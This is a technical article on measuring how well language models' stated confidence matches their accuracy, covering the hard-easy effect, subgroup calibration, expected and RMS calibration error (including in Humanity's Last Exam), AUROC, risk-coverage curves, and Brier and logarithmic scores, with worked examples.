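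Rounding adds little error to a model's stated confidence. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points, and over many answers the upward and downward changes largely cancel. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90.1% of its confidences and was better calibrated on LifeEval than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rounded 48.9%. Errors are much larger when a model's confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

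### Regression to the mean

According to Michael and colleagues, the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. If stated confidence is a noisy indication of the chance of being right, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. This can happen even if the model is not overconfident in general.

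Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, worked this out for people estimating their own quiz scores. Before the quiz, a person expects some average score $m$. Afterwards the person has an impression $y$ of how well it went, which is right on average but imprecise. The most reasonable estimate lies between the two:

$$\text{estimate} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10, and $\alpha = 0.4$. If the quiz is easy and their impression is 9, the estimate is $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 9 = 7.4$, which is too low if the true score is 9. If the quiz is hard and their impression is 2, the estimate is 3.2, which is too high if the true score is 2. This person uses the available information correctly and still shows the hard-easy effect.

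The LifeEval averages can be written in the same form. A straight line through the results for the one-year and 20-year margins gives an $m$ of about 66% and an $\alpha$ of about 0.44. The models stated confidence as if they started at 66% and moved a little over halfway towards the actual probability. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so this one only describes the results and doesn't confirm the explanation.

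In research on people, some of the hard-easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that luck alone can create it. A model with a true accuracy of 75% that always states 75% might by chance score 80% on one test and 70% on another. The first test then looks easy and shows 5 points of underconfidence, while the second looks hard and shows 5 points of overconfidence. This happens because the researcher uses the same score both to judge a test's difficulty and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy.

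The ends of the scale have a similar effect. A model that gets everything right can't be overconfident, and a person who chooses between two answers and rates their confidence on a scale that starts at 50% can't be underconfident if only half their choices are right. Random errors in the stated numbers therefore push the results towards the hard-easy pattern. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-option general-knowledge questions and controlled for these two problems, the pattern almost disappeared.

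LifeEval avoids the problem of luck because it takes both difficulty and the probability of success from life tables, not from whether particular guesses turned out right. The limits of the probability scale could still contribute to the gap between stated and actual probability, since the actual probability for the one-year margin is 9.6%, which leaves much more room to overestimate than to underestimate. But whatever the cause, someone who relies on the stated numbers will be misled on hard questions, and shouldn't expect a gap measured on one test to hold on a harder or easier one.

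Even a correct mean doesn't show how certain the model is of its total score. A mean of 90% over 100 questions implies an expected score of 90, but the model might be nearly certain of scoring between 88 and 92, or might consider 75 quite possible. Michael and colleagues suggest asking the model to estimate its total score and state how certain it is of that estimate.

### Subgroups whose errors cancel

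Questions differ in more than difficulty. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that is perfectly calibrated overall but not within either of two groups of questions. The model states 80% confidence in every answer. Its answers have a 60% or 70% chance of being right in the first group and a 90% or 100% chance in the second, and 80% are right across both groups. A user who asks only questions from the first group will find that 65% of the answers are right, while one who asks only questions from the second will find that 95% are.

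To rule this out, calibration has to hold within each group $g$ as well as at each level of confidence $p$:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid c_i = p,\; g_i = g) = p$$

Calibration within each group is a stricter condition than ordinary calibration, and how strict depends on the groups. No model could meet it for every possible grouping, because a researcher could always mark the answers and then put all the wrong ones in one group. The researcher should therefore choose groups that matter to users, such as medical specialties, before seeing which answers are right.

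Manggala and colleagues tested the problem on two open models, Mistral and Gemma, using questions from MMLU. A program sorted the questions and answers into groups with similar text, and the researchers averaged the calibration error over the groups. The models' stated confidence had an average error between 0.53 and 0.64. Standard corrections, which apply one adjustment to every question, reduced it to between 0.20 and 0.39, and corrections that took the groups into account reduced it to between 0.15 and 0.23. The researchers designed the group-based corrections to lower this error, so an improvement was likely, but the results show that correcting the overall level of confidence leaves substantial errors within groups.

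Newer models have the same problem. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. Each model answered 100 medical questions in each of 20 specialties, then rated its certainty when asked in a second request. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

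Social and preventive medicine also had the lowest accuracy, so the hard-easy effect may partly explain this result too. Boie and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, and they suggest that correct answers in this field may be more ambiguous, which could also make the models look overconfident. Whatever the reason, an average over the 20 specialties would hide the difference from a user who works in only one of them.

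Boie and colleagues also interpret a calibration error of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten. That doesn't follow, because a model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets them all right has a calibration error of 0.10.

Subgroup results are reliable only if each subgroup has enough questions. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error for 100 questions is about 6 points, so a difference of a few points between two specialties may be due to chance. With 20 questions per group, the margin is about 13 points, and some groups will probably look badly calibrated even if none are.

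### When the mean is useful

If a model's gap is known to be near zero, its mean confidence predicts how many errors to expect. A manager would expect about ten errors in 100 answers from each of A, B and D, and each makes exactly ten. The manager can use the mean to estimate the cost of correcting the errors, as long as future questions resemble the tested ones, but can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. The wrong answers are easy to find with B and much harder to find with D.

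Comparing the mean with accuracy also shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall. Statisticians who predict patients' risks of disease call this comparison mean calibration. *Calibration*, a paper on such predictions, lists it as the least strict of four levels. Weak calibration also requires that predictions are not generally too extreme or too moderate, moderate calibration requires agreement at each predicted probability, and strong calibration is stricter still. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains that each level implies the less strict ones, but not the reverse. D meets the requirement for mean calibration but not for weak calibration, because its higher confidence is too high and its lower confidence is too low.

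Knowing the direction of a model's bias is most useful when the bias is the same on all questions. Subtracting 30 points from each of model C's confidences would calibrate it. Subtracting the average gap of 9 points from the confidences in the study by Michael and colleagues would help on the law-school problems but make the models even more underconfident on the science trivia.

Tracking is probably the best argument for the mean. A company could send the same 100 questions to the same model every week and record the mean confidence, without paying anyone to mark the answers. Research on image classifiers gives this idea some support. These programs assign a probability to each possible label for a picture, so their confidence is closer to token confidence than to stated confidence. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports that their average confidence on new kinds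 of images was usually higher than their accuracy, but that the change in average confidence gave a useful estimate of the change in accuracy. The method, as written out in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), is

$$\text{estimated } \bar y_{\text{new}} = \bar y_{\text{old}} - (\bar c_{\text{old}} - \bar c_{\text{new}})$$

Rearranging gives $\bar c_{\text{new}} - \bar y_{\text{new}} = \bar c_{\text{old}} - \bar y_{\text{old}}$, so the method works only if the confidence gap stays constant.

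For stated confidence, the gap often changes. On LifeEval, the models' average confidence fell from 80.5% with the 20-year margin to 34.2% with the one-year margin. The actual probability fell from 92.0% to 9.6%, but the formula, starting from 92.0%, estimates a fall to 45.7%. The estimate gets the direction right but misses almost half of the drop.

That test changed the questions, but a company that tracks one model would keep the questions the same, and the model would be more likely to change. Omar and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on the same medical questions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, mean confidence rose by only 1.8 points while accuracy rose by 17. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, mean confidence fell by 21.1 points while accuracy rose by 7.8. The formula would have estimated GPT-4o's accuracy at 44.9%, but its actual accuracy was 73.8%. These are bigger changes than most updates to a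 single model, but they show that a new version can be both less confident and more accurate.

A change in the mean is still useful for detecting a change in the model. When the questions and the prompt are fixed, the differences between questions cancel out, so even a small change is noticeable. If the confidence in each answer typically shifts by about 10 points up or down from week to week, the margin of error for the change in the mean over 100 questions is about 2 points. A drop of 5 points would then suggest that the provider had changed the model or its settings, but not that the answers had got worse.

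A model's accuracy can also fall sharply without any change in its mean confidence, for example if it states 100% for every answer, as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo did on the logic questions. The company should therefore mark a sample of answers whenever the mean changes, and at regular intervals even when it doesn't.

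## Comparing confidence with accuracy at each level

After marking the answers, a researcher can compare confidence with accuracy at each level instead of only on average. The usual tool is a calibration plot, like the one Dawid described for rain forecasts. Many papers condense the plot into one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which depends on how many answers there are and how the researcher groups them.

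### Drawing a calibration plot

1. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, for example 0–9%, 10–19% and so on up to 90–99%, with a separate group for exactly 100%.
2. Calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy in each group.
3. Plot each group as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal.
4. Write the number of answers next to each point, and add a vertical bar for the margin of error of the accuracy.

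Here are invented results for a model that answered 200 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69% | 20 | 65% | 9 | 45% | 26–66% |
| 80–89% | 40 | 84% | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| 90–99% | 100 | 94% | 85 | 85% | 77–91% |
| 100% | 40 | 100% | 38 | 95% | 83–99% |

All four points lie below the diagonal, so the model was overconfident in every group. The evidence is weakest for the lowest group, because its interval barely includes 65%, so the difference could be due to chance.

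The horizontal position should be the group's mean confidence, not its midpoint. If every answer in the 90–99% group had a confidence of 99%, plotting the group at 95% would hide 4 points of overconfidence. The separate group for 100% follows Michael and colleagues, who wanted to see how often answers stated with certainty were right.

For the vertical bars, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, used the simple formula $a \pm 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the accuracy in a group of $n$ answers. Like the margin of error for a whole test, this is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. The Wilson interval, which the table uses, doesn't have this problem:

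$$\frac{a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If all ten answers in a group are wrong, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

### Expected calibration error

Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, with mean confidence $\bar c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the size of the groups:

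$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar c_k - a_k \rvert$$

For the 200 answers above, this is $(20 \times 20 + 40 \times 14 + 100 \times 9 + 40 \times 5)/200 = 10.3$ points, or 0.103. For the four invented models that all had a mean confidence of 90%, with one group for each number they stated, the calculation is:

| Model | Calculation | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | $\lvert 0.90 - 0.90 \rvert$ | 0 |
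| B | $0.8 \times \lvert 1.00 - 1.00 \rvert + 0.2 \times \lvert 0.50 - 0.50 \rvert$ | 0 |
| C | $\lvert 0.90 - 0.60 \rvert$ | 0.30 |
| D | $0.5 \times \lvert 1.00 - 0.80 \rvert + 0.5 \times \lvert 0.80 - 1.00 \rvert$ | 0.20 |

D's confidence gap was zero, but its ECE shows that it is miscalibrated. ECE doesn't distinguish A from B, even though only B tends to be less confident in the claims it gets wrong.

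ECE can never be smaller than the absolute confidence gap. The gap is the weighted sum of the same differences with their signs left in, so

$$\lvert \bar c - \bar y \rvert = \Bigl\lvert \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar c_k - a_k) \Bigr\rvert \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar c_k - a_k \rvert = \text{ECE}$$

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy on the same answers, because positive and negative differences can cancel in the gap but not in ECE. In the medical study by Omar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a gap of 33.3 points, so its ECE was at least 0.333. A model with a small gap can still have a large ECE.

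The LifeEval results of Michael and colleagues include both kinds. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 18.5 points and an ECE of 0.185. These are equal, which happens only when no group's gap has the opposite sign, so Llama wasn't underconfident in any group. OpenAI's o3 had a gap of only −0.1 points but an ECE of 0.029, so it was overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others.

### How the groups change the result

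Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a group. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at 85% confidence and gets 19 right, then gives 20 answers at 90% and gets 16 right. It is 10 points underconfident at 85% and 10 points overconfident at 90%, so its ECE is 0.10 if each level has its own group. If the two levels share a group, mean confidence and accuracy are both 87.5% and ECE is 0.

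Whether two confidence levels share a group can depend on which endpoint the group includes, a detail few readers would check. For example, 85% and 90% share a group that runs from just above 80% up to and including 90%, but not one that starts at exactly 80% and stops just short of 90%. The ECE formula in Michael and colleagues includes the upper endpoint, while the labels on their calibration plots include the lower one. This would hardly matter for token confidence, which rarely falls exactly on a boundary, but models that state their confidence often write "90%".

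ECE also depends on the number of groups. Model D has an ECE of 0.20 with ten equal groups. With five, its ECE is 0 because its answers at 80% and 100% fall into the same group. Merging groups can lower ECE but never raise it, by the same inequality as before.

This suggests using as many groups as possible, although small groups introduce a different error. For stated confidence, a researcher can often give each common number its own group, because models use only a few different numbers.

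### Errors due to chance

If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, it might get eight, nine or ten right, and only nine produces a difference of zero. On average, the group misses by about 7 percentage points. With 100 answers the average miss is about 2.4 points. For a group of $n$ answers at confidence $p$, it is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, ten each at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% confidence. Its ECE would average about 0.10. With 10,000 answers spread the same way, it would average about 0.01.

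Small studies should report the expected calibration error (ECE) that a perfectly calibrated model would have scored. The researcher can simulate such a model by keeping the stated confidences and randomly marking each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, then calculating ECE and repeating this a few thousand times. The ECE of 0.029 that Meyer and colleagues found for DeepSeek Flash comes from only 99 questions, and a perfectly calibrated model would often have an error at least that large.

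Another option is to subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* does this for squared differences, where the correction is simple:

$$(\bar c_k - a_k)^2 - \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k - 1}$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence, the squared difference between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.0100, and correcting for chance lowers this only to 0.0084. If it gets 8 of 10 right at the same confidence, the squared difference is still 0.0100, but the corrected value is −0.0078. A negative value means the difference between confidence and accuracy was smaller than chance alone would typically produce.

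*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) describes setting the group boundaries so that every group contains the same number of answers, which prevents any group from being very small. It also defines the maximum calibration error, which is the largest difference between average confidence and accuracy in any group. This measure is especially sensitive to chance, since a group with only two answers can easily have the largest difference.

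Equal-size groups suit token confidence better than stated confidence, which can have many ties. Suppose a model states 90% for all 300 answers, and the file lists them in three blocks of 100, one per subject, with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 100%. Overall accuracy is 90%, so a single group would show no error. But if the program makes groups of 100 and leaves tied answers in file order, it will report an ECE of 0.067. That error comes from differences between subjects, and shuffling the file would change it.

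Some methods don't use groups. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smoothed ECE compares confidence with accuracy around each point on the scale, giving nearby answers more weight than distant ones. Kim and Kang used it alongside ten-group ECE and two other estimators to compare stated confidence with token confidence. Switching estimators changed the difference between the two kinds of confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the prompt text before the answer when they read its token probability changed that difference by 0.287 on average.

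### Four levels of calibration

A confidence gap of zero meets only the weakest of the four levels of calibration that statisticians use for medical predictions. To test for the next level, weak calibration, the researcher fits a straight line on the scale of log-odds, where $\pi$ is the probability that an answer with stated confidence $c$ is right:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

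Weak calibration requires $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A model that is right 75% of the time at 90% confidence and 50% of the time at 50% confidence has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so its confidence is too extreme. A model that is right 80% of the time at 90% confidence and 40% of the time at 60% confidence has $\alpha = -0.81$ and $\beta = 1$. The log-odds of its stated confidence are 0.81 too high at both levels, so subtracting 0.81 would correct them.

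The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the researcher has to replace 100% with something like 99% before fitting the line. For models that state 100% in most of their replies, the result will depend heavily on which number the researcher chooses.

A calibration plot checks for moderate calibration, and ECE is meant to measure how far a model falls short of it. A model whose curve weaves above and below the diagonal can be weakly calibrated without being moderately calibrated. Strong calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies for every combination of the facts used to make the prediction, such as a patient's age, sex and blood pressure. No realistic sample is large enough to verify that for a language model.

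### The calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports a calibration error next to most of its accuracy scores. Each model had to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% in one reply. OpenAI's o3-mini then compared the answer with the reference answer and copied out the confidence. Its instructions were to enter 100 if the reply contained no confidence, so a model that omits the number counts as completely certain. Because most answers on the test are wrong, this makes the model look more overconfident.

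The exam uses a *root-mean-square* (RMS) calibration error, which averages the squared differences and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(\bar c_k - a_k)^2}$$

RMS error gives large differences more weight than ECE does, because it squares them. If half of the answers are in a group with no error and half are in a group with an error of 40 points, ECE is 20 points and RMS error is about 28. For the same groups, RMS error is never smaller than ECE, and so never smaller than the absolute confidence gap. Humanity's Last Exam reports RMS error, so its figures aren't directly comparable with an ECE from another paper.

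Scale Labs credits the implementation of this measure on its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard to earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and uses the default settings. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, describes the same measure, with predictions sorted by confidence into groups of 100.

Some of the published errors are too low to be correct. Han and colleagues give the mean confidence as well as the accuracy for four OpenAI models on the exam:

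| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap (points) | Reported RMS error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85.0 | 83 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 82.6 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 58.9 | 57 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34.7 | 34 |

All four errors are below the gap, and only o3's is close enough for rounding to explain the difference. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* suggests a cause. The software library's calibration function, which credits Hendrycks's code, has a loop that stops one group too early, so it leaves out the most confident answers but still divides by the total number of answers. Leaving out 100 of 2,500 answers would reduce an error of 85 points to about 83, which matches the figure for o1, though the exam's own code may differ.

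A bias of two points makes little difference on a test with 2,500 questions, but the bias can be serious on smaller tests. With the default settings, a test with 100 to 199 answers has only one group, so the library's function skips it and returns zero for any model. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer science, follows Humanity's Last Exam but uses groups of 40. The same loop would leave out the 78 most confident proofs, almost a fifth of the total.

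### Results from 2025 and 2026

Phan and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025 and found accuracies from 2.7% to 13.4% and calibration errors from 73 to 89 points. The table compares three of these models with later models from the same companies. The later models' scores are Scale's results, as copied in two versions of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, one from August 2025 and one with figures from May 2026. The last column shows 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is the calibration error the model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

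| Model | Accuracy | RMS error (points) | RMS error at a constant 100% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.5% | 71 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

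Errors have fallen a long way, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 51 is 37 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but only 3 points lower than if it had stated 100% every time. The errors of GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are 18 and 17 points lower than if they had always stated 100%, so they must have stated lower confidence for many answers.

According to Scale Labs, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard in autumn 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The entry with the lowest calibration error, 20 points, had an accuracy of 46.5%. Its mean confidence must have been within about 20 points of its accuracy, because the RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the two.

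Faulty questions and reference answers account for part of these errors. GPT-5.2's calibration error over the full set fell from 45 points on the original exam to 36 on Zhai and colleagues' corrected version, and Grok 4.1's fell from 73 to 63.

Phan and colleagues take the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, meaning that models make up answers and present them as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model can have either one without the other. A model that makes up every answer and gives each a confidence of 0% has a calibration error of zero. A model that answers everything correctly with a confidence of 0% never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible error. Because accuracy on the exam was so low, the high errors do show that the models were far too confident, but not how often they would make up answers if they were free to decline.

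Low errors on the exam need the same caution, because a model can get a low error on a very hard test just by stating lower numbers. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and calculated the error again. This reduced o1's error from 83 to 45 points. For o3, the error was 36 points with random numbers and 34 with its own confidence, which wasn't a significant difference. If o1 had stated 8% for every answer, its error would have been about 3 points.

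On GSM8K, where the same models solved about 96% of the problems, o3's lower confidence increased its error. Its mean confidence was 84%, and its error was 24 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the other three models. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3 still gave no explanation, but its mean confidence rose to 90% and its error fell to 9 points, with almost no change in accuracy.

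## Testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Model A from the earlier example, which states 90% confidence in all 100 of its answers and gets 90 right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. A forum post, *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, describes a similar real case. GPT-4o had the best expected calibration error (ECE) of the models compared, because its almost constant confidence happened to match its almost constant accuracy.

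### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence} + \tfrac12 \times \text{tied pairs}}{n_1\, n_0}$$

A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

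Model B gives 80 right answers at 100%, and ten right and ten wrong answers at 50%. That makes $90 \times 10 = 900$ pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 of them and the other 100 are ties, so AUROC is $(800 + 50)/900 = 0.944$. The same count for all four invented models gives:

| Model | Right answer higher | Tied | Wrong answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0.5 |
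| B | 800 | 100 | 0 | 0.944 |
| C | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 400 | 500 | 0.222 |

D's value is below 0.5 because all its wrong answers have a stated confidence of 100%, while more than half of its right answers have 80%. A value this low in real data is a reason to look for a processing mistake, such as reading the probability of being wrong as the probability of being right.

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences. Halving all of them can ruin a model's calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, which is why Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure beside ECE. Across their 20 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 and an average ECE of 0.433, so it ranked the answers moderately well but was far from the actual accuracy.

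The small Gemma model that Cacioli trained to state either 5% or 95% is another example. Training raised its AUROC from 0.554 to 0.774, but its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Of the answers it gave at 95%, 77.1% were right, compared with 22.3% of those at 5%. Like model D, it has a mean confidence close to its accuracy but a large ECE, about 0.18. Cacioli describes the result as exploratory because the training he had planned in advance lowered AUROC to 0.509.

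Some researchers instead use the *gamma* correlation, which leaves out ties. It is the number of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, minus the number in which the wrong one does, divided by the sum of the two. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) compared people, ChatGPT and Google's Bard at predicting American football results. ChatGPT's confidence was well calibrated on average, but gamma was only .05 to .24 for all the groups, including the people.

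Leaving out ties can make gamma misleading for models that repeat the same number. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence in every answer except one wrong one, for which it states 50%. Gamma is 1, the highest possible value, although nine of the ten wrong answers have the same stated confidence as the right ones. AUROC for the same set of answers is 0.55.

An AUROC is also imprecise when there are few errors, however many right answers there are. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2.

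### Accepting only the confident answers

AUROC summarises performance across all possible confidence thresholds, but a user often needs only one. For example, a company might accept answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% and send the rest to a person.

| Model | Accepted | Errors among the accepted answers | Right answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 10 |
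| C | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 10 | 50 |

With D, the error rate among the accepted answers is 20%, twice the rate for its answers as a whole.

A researcher can see the effect of every threshold by sorting the answers from most to least confident and plotting the error rate among the answers kept against the share kept. The curve for A is flat at 10%. The curve for B stays at zero until 80% of the answers are kept, then climbs to 10%. The curve for D starts at 20% and falls to 10%. Every curve ends at the model's overall error rate because all the answers are kept at that point.

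The average height of this curve is the AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve), and lower is better. Kim and Kang calculate the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, with tied answers in random order, and average these rates. This gives 0.10 for A, 0.011 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.169 for D. A and C have equally uninformative confidence, so their AURCs differ only because their accuracy differs.

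A model that states only a few different confidence values gives users few thresholds for rejecting answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of short texts and state its confidence. The model used only eight values, and it stated 95% in more than half of its replies. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy would have to move to the next threshold and reject 39.7%.

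Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer-grained confidence scores by using the probabilities the model assigned to each digit of the number, instead of just the digits it wrote. They could then reach 98% accuracy on the remaining answers by rejecting 28.1% of them. This method works only with models whose token probabilities are available.

They also found that how a program connects the points on such a curve can reverse a ranking. They plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and by convention accuracy is 100% when every answer is rejected. For model A, a straight line from 90% to 100% has an average height of 95%. But no threshold achieves the accuracies between those endpoints, because A's answers can only be accepted or rejected all together. Keeping the curve flat at 90% until the next achievable threshold gives the correct average of 90%.

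Sample agreement had the best average of the five methods compared (0.808) with straight lines between points, but the worst (0.683) with steps. Four samples per question allow very few levels of agreement, so the straight lines covered long stretches with no thresholds.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* judges the size of the numbers as well as their order. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the correctness label:

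$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a model scores 0 only if it states 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one. Each of A's right answers adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong answer adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so its score is $(90 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.81)/100 = 0.09$. B scores 0.05, C 0.33 and D 0.12.

Squaring the difference gives the score a useful property. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$. The expected score is

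$$p\,(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p\,(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is smallest when $c = p$. If the true probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score *strictly proper* if a forecaster's true belief is the only forecast with the best expected score.

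The absolute difference $\lvert c - y \rvert$ is not a proper score. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% confidence gives an expected difference of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. A leaderboard that used this score would therefore rank a model that overstates its confidence above one that reports it accurately.

Whether a scoring rule is proper matters more directly in training than in scoring a finished test, because a score given after the model has replied gives it no incentive. *ConfTuner* uses a version of the Brier score to train models to state their confidence, and includes a proof that this version is also proper.

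### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the Brier score into three parts. If a model states confidence $p_k$ in $n_k$ of its $n$ answers, and a share $a_k$ of those are right, then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

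Calibration error is the square of the root-mean-square error that Humanity's Last Exam reports. *Resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a higher value improves the score. *Uncertainty* depends only on overall accuracy and is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
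| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A and B are equally accurate and both perfectly calibrated, so resolution accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

D has some resolution even though it is more accurate when it is less confident, because squaring removes the direction of the difference. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each part is a difference between Brier scores. Replacing each of D's stated confidences with the actual accuracy at that level changes 100% to 80% and 80% to 100%. This improves the score from 0.12 to 0.08, and the improvement of 0.04 is the calibration error. Stating the overall accuracy of 90% every time would score 0.09, which is 0.01 worse than the corrected confidences, and that difference is the resolution.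 D's numbers are therefore slightly useful to someone who knows its record and can reverse them.

A model with worse calibration can have a better (lower) Brier score. If C lowered its confidence to 60% for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24. D would still do better, at 0.12, even though its confidence is off by 20 percentage points at both levels.

The three parts add up exactly only if every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. Grouping nearby values and using their mean leaves a small remainder. Very small groups also make the resolution misleading. If each of 100 answers had its own confidence value, accuracy in every group would be 0% or 100%, and the resolution would look perfect whatever those values were.

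### The logarithmic score

According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), every proper score splits into similar parts. The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\bigr]$$

The logarithmic score is 0.325 for A, 0.139 for B and 0.984 for C. D's score is infinite because D has wrong answers at 100% confidence, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single such answer among a million would make the score infinite.

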